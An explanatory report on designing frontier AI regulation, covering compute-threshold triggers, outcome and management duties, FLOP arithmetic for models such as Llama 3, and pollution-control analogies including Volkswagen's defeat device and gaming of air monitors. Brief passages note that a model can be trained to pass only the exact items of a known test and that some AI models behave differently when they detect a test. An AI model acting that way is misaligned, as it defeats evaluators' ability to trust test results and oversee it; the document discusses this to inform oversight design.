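# Outcome standards, input thresholds and management duties as triggers for frontier AI regulation

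## What a trigger is, what a duty is, and how training compute is counted

Frontier AI regulation is law that applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. These models can write software, explain laboratory methods or operate other programs, and thousands of products may run on a single one. Since 2023 the European Union, the US federal government and several American states have written rules for such models, largely out of concern about catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or very large damage. A lawmaker who wants to regulate only the frontier has to separate a handful of developers from a large industry. Most laws so far do this by how much computation a developer used for training. Critics want rules tied to what a model can do or to the harm it causes. Others care less about the dividing line than about making developers study and control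 the risks their models pose.

### Triggers and duties

A trigger is the test that decides whether an obligation applies to a developer, a model or a plant. A duty is what the covered party must then do. For example, under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, a business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue is exempt from certain record-keeping obligations. Revenue is the trigger and record-keeping is the duty. Revenue works as a trigger because officials can check it, even though it does not itself harm workers.

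*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses that example. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an AI safety bill. It describes the design problem as deciding "which entities must comply with which obligations", and defines a threshold as a fixed value of some quantity above which an entity faces more scrutiny. The quantity can describe the developer (number of employees), the resources used to build the model (money or computation), the model itself (its score on a test of finding software flaws) or its reach (number of users). An input threshold is a trigger set on something that goes into making the product, such as computation, training data or pounds of a chemical.

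In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, divide the lawmaker's task more finely, into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric corresponds to those models, at what value of the metric the concern begins, and what to require above that value. The first four questions are about the trigger, and the last is about the duty.

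A compute threshold is therefore a trigger, while an outcome standard is a duty to achieve or avoid a result. A law can use both, though people often present them as alternatives. A road authority can set a speed limit for lorries over a certain weight, and a legislature could require everyone above a threshold of 10^26 operations to reach some measured level of safety.

In practice, an input threshold more often triggers a management duty. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how Congress did this for chemical plants in 1990, when it told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to list dangerous chemicals and write management practices for firms that use more than a specified level of them. According to Heim and Koessler's summary, the European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations to evaluate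 the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

An outcome can serve as the trigger or as the duty. In *Performance-Based Regulation*, a summary of a workshop of regulators and academics, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2002) note that measured performance may be the legal command or may decide which tier of rules applies to a firm. Two of the American rules that Bommasani and colleagues cite as thresholds show the difference. A plant that emits, or could emit, 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year (250 in some industries) needs a permit, so the emission is a trigger. A children's product may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead in any part a child can reach. This limit is a duty, because a product that exceeds it is unlawful rather than subject to extra scrutiny or paperwork.

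An objection to the trigger may leave the duty intact, and vice versa. If training compute tracks danger badly, the trigger covers harmless models or misses harmful ones, but that doesn't settle whether the covered developers should write plans or pass tests. If developers write plans and ignore them, that counts against the duty, and moving the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would not fix it. The choice of trigger and the choice of duty still affect each other. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude metric should trigger only light, provisional requirements, and that burdensome, final ones should wait for a metric that measures the risk more directly. In their scheme, compute is a first filter, and a capability threshold (a trigger set on what a model can do) then determines which safeguards a developer must adopt.

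### Three kinds of duty

Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's work into planning, acting and output, and sort rules by the stage at which the regulator steps in. To reduce the danger of fire in a theatre, a technology standard would specify the equipment or practice, such as sprinklers of a certain type, inspected every six months. An outcome standard would require the owner to be able to get everybody out within a set number of minutes, using any mix of doors, ushers and signs. A management-based duty would require the owner to work out how a fire could start and spread in that particular building, write a plan for controlling it and, usually, follow the plan. Regulatory theorists have studied the conditions that determine how well each type works.

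Outcome standards, also called performance standards, can be loose or tight. In a railway example from Coglianese and colleagues, a loose standard requires the company to control the plants beside the track so that they do not become a fire hazard, while a tight one requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. The loose standard leaves both the company and the inspector more room for judgement.

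A tight enough outcome standard starts to resemble a technology standard. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, quotes a US court that said in 1988 that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark differs little from a rule requiring cars to have lights. Mercatus replies that the court perhaps lacked imagination, since later technology may offer a cheaper way to see in the dark.

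A committee of the US National Academies built a grid to clear up the confusion that rival classifications of rules had caused. In the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on high-hazard industries, the committee asked two things of any rule. Does it command a means or an end? And does it aim at one contributor to the problem (micro) or at the whole problem (macro)? The three kinds of duty fill three of the four cells:

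| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Technology standard: install a particular type of valve | Outcome standard: limit sulfur dioxide emissions to a certain level |
| Macro | Management-based duty: establish and carry out a safety management programme | General duty or liability: avoid a transportation accident |

The remaining cell, macro and ends, contains liability for harm. Liability rules don't prescribe any action, but the prospect of having to pay can still change behaviour beforehand. The committee gives the example of a cleaner putting a warning sign on a wet floor.

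In 2017 Cary Coglianese and Thomas Menzies, who had both worked on the study, complained in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* that people sometimes call management rules "performance-based". A management rule doesn't require any particular level of performance, so a theatre owner can analyse the hazards, write the plan, follow it faithfully and still lose the building without breaking the rule. The same is true of an AI law that requires a safety framework, which is a developer's written policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models.

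### Harm, proxy outcome and capability

The word "outcome" is also ambiguous. The size of a car's engine is an input. The car's top speed is a capability, which the manufacturer can measure on a test track without hurting anyone. The speed at which people drive the car past a school is a proxy outcome, a measurable result that can lead to harm and that a rule can use in place of the harm itself. Injuries to children hit by the car are the realised harm.

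For an AI model, realised harm would include deaths from an attack that the model helped somebody carry out. A proxy outcome might be the number of times a year that a deployed model enters computers without permission. Capability is what testers demonstrate or judge that the model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software. Whether capability leads to harm depends on other factors, and Heim and Koessler point to the number and willingness of malicious actors, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack. Two models with equal test scores can therefore carry different risks.

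These quantities also become measurable at different times. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, can test capability only once it has a model, and learns the effect on the public only after release. A rule about handling training data cannot sensibly depend on the number of users, because training is over before anyone knows that number. Bommasani and colleagues also note that it matters who does the measuring. An earlier New York rule on AI let each company decide whether the rule covered it, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

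The harms that motivate all these laws have rarely or never occurred, so a regulator cannot count them. An inspector can monitor a chimney that smokes every day, but participants told Coglianese and colleagues that for rare catastrophes, regulators have to predict performance because they cannot measure it directly. A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence that a law works. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe were 1 percent a year and a good law halved it. The chance of ten years with no catastrophe would then be about 90 percent without the law and 95 percent with it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that evidence for AI policy has to include modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other industries, as well as observed harms.

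### Counting the operations

Training compute is easy to count, unlike catastrophic harm. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A developer trains it by feeding it data and adjusting the parameters so that its predictions improve. Text is fed in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which runs at up to 312 trillion operations per second and at that speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week.

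For language models, engineers use a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains where the six comes from. For each token, the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (roughly one multiplication and one addition). It then works backward to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

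Meta's Llama 3 models serve as a worked example, because Meta published the figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). One of them has 70 billion parameters, and the training corpus held about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The largest has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

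Meta gives the same total. Two thresholds recur in the law, the European Union's at 10^25 and an American one at 10^26. President Biden set the American threshold in a 2023 executive order (since rescinded), and state laws have adopted it. For scale, the table also includes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with figures from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^25 | Multiple of 10^26 |
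|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 | 0.38 |

The 70-billion-parameter model is below both thresholds, while the 405-billion-parameter model is well above the European threshold but below the American one. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for one of 10^26 about $70 million, at 2024 prices and on an optimistic assumption about rental rates.

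The result depends on the amount of training text as well as the model's size. The 70-billion-parameter model would have crossed 10^25 if it had been trained on 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and developers do train on that much text. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that uses the same formula, lists several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models at 36 trillion tokens each. One of them has 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-3, but took over five times as much computation to train.

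Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters go into the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would take 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. If a regulator wrongly entered all trillion parameters, the result would be twenty times higher and well above the European threshold.

The approximation leaves out some operations, mainly those that grow with the length of the texts. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared it with a detailed calculation, which gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. They also describe a second method, which requires no knowledge of the model's design. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved, typically 20 to 60 percent. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each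 with a peak near 10^15 operations per second. At an assumed 40 percent of peak speed, these chips would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give for large training runs. Even when outsiders must guess some of the inputs, the two methods agree to within a factor of two.

It is harder to decide which computation counts as training. After pre-training, the main run, developers refine a model in further stages. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because in 2024 the later stages usually added only about 1 percent to its computation. The largest addition they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14 percent. The recitals of the EU's Act include the later stages and the computation used to generate synthetic training data. A year after Heim and Koessler, Erben and colleagues found that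 the boundary between stages was already blurring. The choice makes no difference for most models. But if a developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and refinement added 14 percent, the model would exceed the EU threshold only if the later stages counted.

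## When each kind of rule should work: the theory of regulatory design

Coglianese and Lazer start by imagining officials who can learn everything about an industry at no cost. It would not matter which kind of rule these officials wrote. They could write a technology standard that named the right equipment for every firm and changed whenever something better came along. They could also measure the harm each firm does and charge the firm for it, or read each firm's safety plan and see at once whether it was any good. Real officials have limited budgets and know less than the firms do, so the best rule is the one that provides a given level of protection at the lowest total cost, including the cost of designing the rule and checking that firms obey it.

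The theory also assumes that a firm can usually find out more cheaply than the government how to reduce a harm. But the firm has little reason to spend money looking or to share what it finds.

Under these conditions, the choice of rule depends mainly on two things. One is how much it costs the regulator to measure the firm's output, meaning the harm or something closely correlated with it. The other is how alike the firms are, both with each other and over time. A hundred identical factories that all replaced their machinery every six months would count as unlike for this purpose, because a rule about the machinery would soon be out of date. Coglianese and Lazer combine the two in a grid:

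| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms unlike, or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm cheap to measure** | Technology standard or outcome standard | Outcome standard |
| **Harm costly to measure** | Technology standard | Management-based duty |

The National Academies committee describes an example of each kind of rule from pipelines. Steel pipe corrodes from the outside in much the same way everywhere, and a low-voltage current prevents it, so American and Canadian regulators require the current. Pipes also burst under too much pressure. The safe pressure depends on the steel, the thickness of the wall and the method of manufacture, but a formula combines these into a single limit, and the operator may choose any combination of the three that stays within it. The third danger is people digging into the pipe. The likelihood of this and the number of people it would hurt depend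 on whether the pipe runs under a field, a suburb or a factory. American operators therefore have to write their own programmes for preventing such damage, as well as use a system that lets people call before they dig.

The management duty gets its cell in the grid largely by elimination. A technology standard would fit some firms badly, and the regulator could not check an outcome standard, so it tells the firms to do the analysis themselves. The National Academies committee adds a more positive argument, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow. In complex systems, small failures happen all the time and do no damage until two or more combine in a way nobody expected. A rule about valves or alarms deals with one contributor to an accident, so a regulator relying on such rules alone would have to foresee every dangerous combination. A management duty requires the firm to examine the whole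 system, and regulators in the committee's case studies use it to cover the risk their narrower rules leave.

### Inputs as stand-ins for harm

Regulators can sometimes calculate an output instead of measuring it directly. In a footnote, Coglianese and Lazer point out that officials can work out a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs. This works because a tonne of carbon, completely burned, produces about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide in any furnace and in any year. A company can lower its calculated emissions only by burning less carbon, which is what the regulator wants.

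Training compute does not reliably predict harm. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and get models of different ability because their data and methods differ, and better methods later produce the same ability with less compute. Ability is itself only loosely tied to harm. Compute is like a fuel whose carbon content varies by supplier and changes every year, so an official who knew only how much fuel a plant burned could not tell whether the plant had exceeded an emission limit.

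This rules out compute as the measure in an outcome standard. A trigger only has to separate the models worth examining from the rest, so a looser link to danger may be enough. To see how loose, suppose in an invented example that developers release 200 models, and the 20 most dangerous ought to face extra scrutiny. Nobody can observe danger directly, so the law covers the models that score highest on some proxy. Assume that danger and the proxy both follow a bell curve, and let the correlation between them fall from 1 (a perfect link) to 0 (no link). A miss is one of the 20 that the trigger fails to cover, and a false alarm is any other model that it covers. The table gives the average number of each, rounded to whole models, for a strict trigger that covers 20 models and a broad one that covers 60.

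| Correlation | Misses, 20 covered | False alarms, 20 covered | Misses, 60 covered | False alarms, 60 covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 16 | 16 | 10 | 50 |
| 0 | 18 | 18 | 14 | 54 |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, which would be very high for a measure of this sort, the strict trigger misses 6 of the 20 dangerous models, because many models lie close to the line and small errors put them on the wrong side. At 0.6, it misses more than half of the 20.

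With a correlation of 0.6, lowering the threshold to cover 60 models instead of 20 catches seven additional dangerous models but adds 33 false alarms. That is worth doing if a miss harms society more than about five times as much as a false alarm. It easily does if the duty is to file a report and a miss might mean a catastrophe. If the duty is to wait a year for a licence, the answer is less clear. Heim and Koessler's advice to attach only light requirements to a crude metric follows from this trade-off. With no correlation, lowering the threshold just adds 40 models at random.

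The correlation is fixed in the example, but firms change their behavior in response to triggers. The National Academies committee cites a study of American risk management rules for hazardous chemicals, which found that some smaller firms stored chemicals off-site to stay below the threshold. Some of those chemicals ended up in unsafe conditions, so the trigger increased the danger.

### Rare harm as the measured output

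An outcome standard needs a more precise measure than a trigger does, because the regulator has to decide whether a particular company has broken the law. For catastrophic risk, the obvious measure is the number of catastrophes. If a law required each developer to keep its risk of causing one below 1 in 10,000 a year, the regulator would need to know how long a group of developers must go without a catastrophe to show that they were meeting the limit.

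Call one developer operating for one year a developer-year. If catastrophes happen at an average rate of r per developer-year, the chance of seeing none in n developer-years is e^(−rn). The usual 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

Ten developers that operate for five years without a catastrophe provide 50 clean developer-years. The upper bound is then 3/50, or 6 percent a year for each developer. At that rate, the ten together would cause a catastrophe about every 20 months, so five clean years rule out only very high rates. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000 a year, the regulator would need about 30,000 clean developer-years, which would take ten developers 3,000 years. Even this is optimistic because it assumes a constant rate, and a clean record with the models of 2023 is weak evidence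 about the safety of much more capable ones.

A single catastrophe would also leave the yearly rate per developer very uncertain. After one event in 50 developer-years, a 90 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.1 percent to 9.5 percent.

Offshore drilling's safety record misled people in this way. In early 2010, many observers thought that American safety rules for drilling were working well, and President Obama said that new technology had made drilling significantly safer. Weeks later, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and spilling millions of barrels of oil. In the National Academies committee's view, the weaknesses of the rules were already apparent in principle but had not yet shown up in the accident data. Data on everyday accidents would not necessarily have helped because, as the committee notes, a regulator can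 reduce ordinary injuries on drilling jobs or helicopter flights with little effect on the risk of an explosion or a capsizing.

A regulator might count near misses instead of catastrophes, since there are more of them. Suppose one serious near miss in 1,000 turns into a catastrophe. The regulator could then show that the catastrophe risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year by showing that there is less than one near miss every ten years, and 30 developer-years without a near miss would be enough. This shorter record is enough only if the figure of 1,000 is right. If one near miss in 50 turns into a catastrophe, the same record shows only that the risk is below 1 in 500 a year. The regulator cannot learn the true figure from experience unless some catastrophes have happened.

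The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* (2018) reaches a similar judgement about high-hazard industries. Data on near misses may not track the risk of major accidents closely enough to support an enforceable standard, but they can still help regulators see the effects of their rules and help firms check themselves. Norway's offshore regulator has used such data to build an index of major-accident risk, which suggests that the risk fell by about half in a decade. According to the National Academies committee, Norway has had too few major accidents to verify the figure, and even if it is right, nobody can tell how much of the fall the regulations caused.

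Regulators can also be tempted to choose whatever is easiest to measure. The National Academies committee calls this the streetlight effect, after the drunk who looks for his keys under a lamp-post because the light is better there. When a test carries legal weight, firms may learn to pass it without solving the underlying problem. For example, a developer could train its model to refuse the exact questions on a known test without training it to refuse the same questions in other words. Regulators can guard against this by also tracking measures that are not part of the standard. A test can have side effects even when firms meet it honestly. Rules on child-resistant packaging, for instance, can produce medicine bottles that many adults can't open.

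### Planning, implementation and paper plans

If officials can neither count catastrophes nor trust a substitute, the grid leaves them with a management duty. They then have to decide whether to require planning, or the carrying out of plans, or both. Coglianese and Lazer analyse this as a decision that a firm makes in two steps. Planning costs the firm an amount C. Once it has a plan, it learns the payoff M from carrying it out, which may be negative. The firm expects a penalty P1 if it does not plan, and a penalty P2 if it plans but does nothing further. It can therefore end up in three positions:

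| What the firm does | What it gains or loses |
|---|---|
| Makes no plan | −P1 |
| Plans, then shelves the plan | −C − P2 |
| Plans and carries out the plan | M − C |

A firm that cares only about money carries out its plan when M is greater than −P2, meaning that acting costs less than the expected penalty for not acting. Suppose a plant owner learns through planning that the plant needs a $2 million repair that will bring them no benefit. If inspectors catch one offender in ten and the fine is $5 million, the expected penalty is $500,000, so the owner does not make the repair. At that rate of detection, the fine would have to exceed $20 million for the owner to make it.

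What the law has to require depends on how far the firm's interests already overlap with the public's:

| Would the firm expect planning to pay? | Would carrying out the plan pay? | What the law has to require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, and openness about how the firm made it |
| No | No | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is probably the most common. They give the example of food, where investigators often cannot trace contamination to a particular plant, so the plant's owner gains too little from either planning or acting. A frontier AI developer is probably in the same position with catastrophic risk, since most of the loss would fall on other people, while delaying a release would cost the developer money immediately.

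Requiring firms to carry out their plans without also requiring them to plan can discourage planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10 percent chance that a study of its processes will find a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm, so the firm will pay for it if it costs less than that. Now suppose the law requires the firm to act on whatever it finds, and there is also a 10 percent chance that the study will find an improvement that helps only the public and costs the firm $2 million. The expected value of the study falls to minus $100,000, and a firm that would have done the study voluntarily now prefers not to. Similarly, a developer that has to fix every danger its tests reveal has a reason to run fewer tests.

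If the law requires both, the firm can no longer avoid planning, but it still has a reason to spend as little as possible on the analysis, choose the cheapest measures, and leave out hazards that an inspector would be unlikely to spot. Coglianese and Lazer argue that a management duty is meant to use the firm's own knowledge, yet the hazards that only the firm's engineers can recognise are also the easiest to hide. The result may be a paper plan. Some people in the offshore industry call this "pencil-whipping", which the National Academies committee explains as thick documentation of a safety system that has little to do with how people actually work.

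Regulators can make paper plans less likely in several ways, each with a drawback. They can specify in detail what a plan must contain, which makes violations easier to identify but removes some of the flexibility that justified a management duty. They can require plans to be approved in advance, if they have the staff to review them. They can bring in outside auditors, although an auditor whom the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Inspectors can check equipment more easily than daily practice. An inspector who visits a food plant once a year can see whether it has installed a refrigerator, but not whether the staff clean the worktops every day. Similarly, an inspector could confirm in one visit that an AI developer had bought monitoring software, but would need much longer to find out whether anyone acts on the alerts.

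### Does AI call for management duties?

Coglianese has since applied the theory to AI with Colton Crum, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame. Their paper *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025) responds to politicians' frequent calls for "guardrails" on AI by arguing that a guardrail works only where someone knows the route of the road. AI systems differ in purpose, internal design and training data, all of which change quickly. Their harms are just as varied, so a fixed rule can miss its target. For example, a ban on using race as a variable will not stop a model from discriminating if it can pick up the same pattern from postal codes. Uniform performance tests suit narrow products such as car brakes, which should pass the same test whether or not they use AI. A general-purpose model has no single task to test. In a chapter for an Oxford handbook, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue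 that one-size-fits-all rules therefore fail for these models, and that performance standards and liability also have problems.

They propose a leash instead, which would let developers explore under human oversight. The law would require a developer to document what a system is for, look for ways it could fail or do harm, test it, act on the results and keep repeating the process, with regulators or outside auditors checking the work. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) reaches the same conclusion. It argues that testing before release would have to anticipate every harmful task, setting and tool, including tools invented after the model passed its tests.

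The argument from variety is weaker for frontier regulation than for AI in general. Coglianese and Crum have in mind everything from film recommendations to self-driving cars, whereas frontier laws cover a handful of developers that build broadly similar systems using similar methods. In terms of the grid, these firms are fairly alike at any one moment, but their technology keeps changing. A fixed rule may work well for parts of the problem that change slowly, which might include protecting a model's parameters from theft. Coglianese and Crum accept that some targeted rules can accompany a management duty. For instance, the law might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line to a user who asks how to harm himself.

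They also think the trigger should depend on both the system and its setting, just as a German shepherd needs a stronger leash than a lapdog, and any dog needs a leash more in a playground than in a wilderness. For AI, they suggest asking whether the law would regulate a human who did the same task, and what is the worst that could happen. This bases the trigger on potential harm, which is ideally what it should be based on. But somebody has to judge each system, and that is hardest for general-purpose models, because nobody can list their tasks in advance. A compute threshold is a crude way to avoid making that judgement.

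Coglianese and Lazer end their article by conceding the most serious difficulty for management duties. They say the conditions that make other rules impractical may also make it harder for officials to tell what good management is. A food regulator can at least test the meat, but a regulator who cannot measure the harm cannot easily find out which of two safety plans works better. If firms differ and their technology keeps changing, there is also no standard plan to compare them with. Coglianese and Lazer answer that a management duty only has to be better than the alternatives, not perfect, and where nobody can measure the harm or prescribe a remedy, the alternatives may be no better. Their answer is a reason to prefer a management duty to another kind of rule, but it is not evidence that the duty will prevent a catastrophe. The National Academies committee found only one study in any field,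 on toxic pollution, that could support a causal claim for management duties.

Critics of current AI policy say that this difficulty has already appeared. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or sidestepped its own commitments in the past two years. But officials could enforce such a requirement only if they could tell whether a developer's practices were adequate.

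Offshore regulators give some idea of what this takes. British officials review an operator's safety plan in detail before work begins, then spend days on the platform talking to workers and managers. Norway sends teams of specialists to operators' onshore control rooms. According to the National Academies committee, the two countries employ relatively large staffs to oversee fewer than 500 facilities, while the American regulator has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000. The US pipeline regulator has had trouble hiring and keeping qualified people, partly because industry pays more. In Canada, a full audit of one pipeline operator's management systems can take nearly a year. A regulator of frontier AI would have only a few companies to watch, so it could examine each as closely as British officials examine an offshore operator. However, it would have to hire from the same small pool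 of experts as the companies, and a company might well replace the model under review before a year-long audit was finished.

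## Pollution control: emission limits, monitoring and toxics planning laws

Sulphur dioxide damages lungs and causes acid rain. Power plants release it all day from a limited number of tall stacks, so regulators can measure it more easily than almost any other harm. Under Coglianese and Lazer's theory, an outcome standard suits a harm like this, and Congress adopted one in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act.

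The law capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from the country's power plants. The final limit, from 2010, was 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what the plants had emitted in 1980. The government issued tradable allowances for one ton each, and at the end of each year a plant had to surrender one for every ton it had emitted. To comply, a plant could install a scrubber, switch to coal with less sulphur, run for fewer hours, or buy allowances from a plant that could cut emissions more cheaply. From 2000 the law covered nearly all generating units that burned fossil fuel and could produce more than 25 megawatts. This trigger was about as crude as a compute threshold, since two units of the same size can release very different amounts of sulphur, but the duty it imposed depended on a plant's actual emissions.

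### Continuous measurement at the stack

Coal plants had to install instruments that measure the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the stack, and the flow of gas through it, at least once every 15 minutes. Multiplying the two gives the emissions for each hour:

pounds of sulphur dioxide per hour = 1.66 × 10^−7 × concentration (parts per million) × flow (cubic feet per hour)

A stack with a pollutant concentration of 500 parts per million and a flow of 60 million cubic feet an hour releases about 4,980 pounds (2.5 tons) an hour. A plant running at that rate all year would need about 21,800 allowances.

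To stop operators from saving allowances by switching the monitor off on high-emission days, the rules require them to fill any gap in the record with substitute figures. These assume higher emissions as the outage gets longer and the monitor's track record gets worse. Operators also have to check the instruments against known gases and, periodically, against a separate set of measurements. For each ton not covered by an allowance, a plant automatically owed $2,000, adjusted for inflation, and lost an allowance from the following year. In the 1990s an allowance usually cost less than $200, so running short made little financial sense unless the plant could also make the monitor under-record its emissions.

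Almost every plant complied, and sulphur dioxide emissions from the plants in the programme fell from about 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5.1 million in 2010. The cap contributed to this fall, as did cheaper transport of low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and later rules that required further cuts. People can agree on how much the plants emitted even if they disagree about why emissions fell.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

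There are too many cars to monitor every exhaust pipe, so American regulators approved each model based on laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. The diesels that Volkswagen sold in the United States from 2009 were legally limited to 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, which let the company avoid difficult compromises over fuel consumption, durability and cost. American law bans such mechanisms, known as defeat devices.

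In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars driven on ordinary roads with portable analysers on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted using software to cheat emissions tests in September 2015, when regulators would not approve its diesels for the next model year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, nearly half a million of them in the United States. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of the cost of buying back or repairing the American cars.

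The limit was precise, and the violation was easy to prove once somebody measured emissions on the road. Until then, a car could pass every official test and still exceed the limit whenever its owner drove it. The European Union added on-road tests to its approval procedure in 2017. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect a test, even though nobody programmed them to.

### Air quality on the days nobody measures

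A regulator's monitoring can also leave gaps in time. The Clean Air Act sets limits on fine particles in outdoor air, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a network of monitors to decide which counties meet them. A county that fails faces tighter controls on its factories, and its state can lose federal highway money. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a particle monitor cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and about $21,000 to run every sixth day. The agency therefore let many sites measure only one day in six, and each year it published the next year's monitoring dates.

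In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings to track pollution on the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight particles in the air scatter and absorb, which gives a rough estimate of pollution for each ten-by-ten-kilometre square. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. The comparison is unusually free of confounding, because there is no reason for weather or traffic to follow a six-day cycle.

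The air was on average 1.6 percent more polluted on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7 percent when the county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and it disappeared when recent air quality had been good. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors that followed the same calendar but measured hazardous pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites whose monitors later closed, the gap had been about 2.1 percent. It disappeared after the closures because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored. This suggests that somebody had been cutting pollution briefly while the monitors were running, without raising it on other days to compensate.

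The factories probably did not act alone. They would have had to coordinate with each other, and they don't usually see the previous month's readings. Local governments do, and Zou found signs that they took part. Many of them issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 such warnings from 2004 to 2013 and found that they were about 10 percent more likely to start on a monitored day. That amounts to only about 100 extra warnings, so the warnings can explain only part of the gap.

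A more recent review, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), repeated the exercise with newer data, which combine satellite readings with weather and ground measurements. Its results do not match Zou's schedule by schedule:

| Monitoring schedule | Extra pollution on unmonitored days, Zou (2001–2013) | Extra pollution when the monitor was off, Inspector General (2014–2020) |
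|---|---|---|
| One day in six | 1.6% | Inconclusive |
| One day in three | Under 0.3%, not statistically significant | About 9% |
| Every day | None | About 4% |

The figures for daily sites measure different things. Zou checked whether pollution near these sites followed the six-day calendar, which gave nobody there a reason to act. The Inspector General looked at days when a daily monitor was out of service. A state agency can choose when to take a monitor offline, and federal rules allow a lot of missing data, so the gap could reflect manipulation or faults that happen to coincide with bad air. The disagreement about sites that measure one day in three is harder to explain. Zou did find some response at such sites when no daily monitor was nearby.

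The EPA Office of Inspector General found dirtier air on unmonitored days at 36 percent of the sites that measured intermittently, compared with 4 percent of the daily ones, though it found no proof of malice at any particular site. If regulators counted the unmeasured pollution, 18 percent of the sites with such a gap would fail the national standard instead of meeting it. The Inspector General recommended that the EPA stop publishing the monitoring calendar widely and use satellite data to look for suspicious sites, and the agency agreed. A government that tests AI models could likewise keep the timing and content of some tests secret and compare the results with a source the developer doesn't control.

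### A duty to plan: the Massachusetts act

Toxic chemicals are harder to regulate by outcome than sulphur dioxide. There are hundreds of them, they leave a plant through air, water, soil and waste lorries, and a pound of one may be far more dangerous than a pound of another. In 1989 Massachusetts passed the Toxics Use Reduction Act, which the state describes as the first comprehensive state law on pollution prevention.

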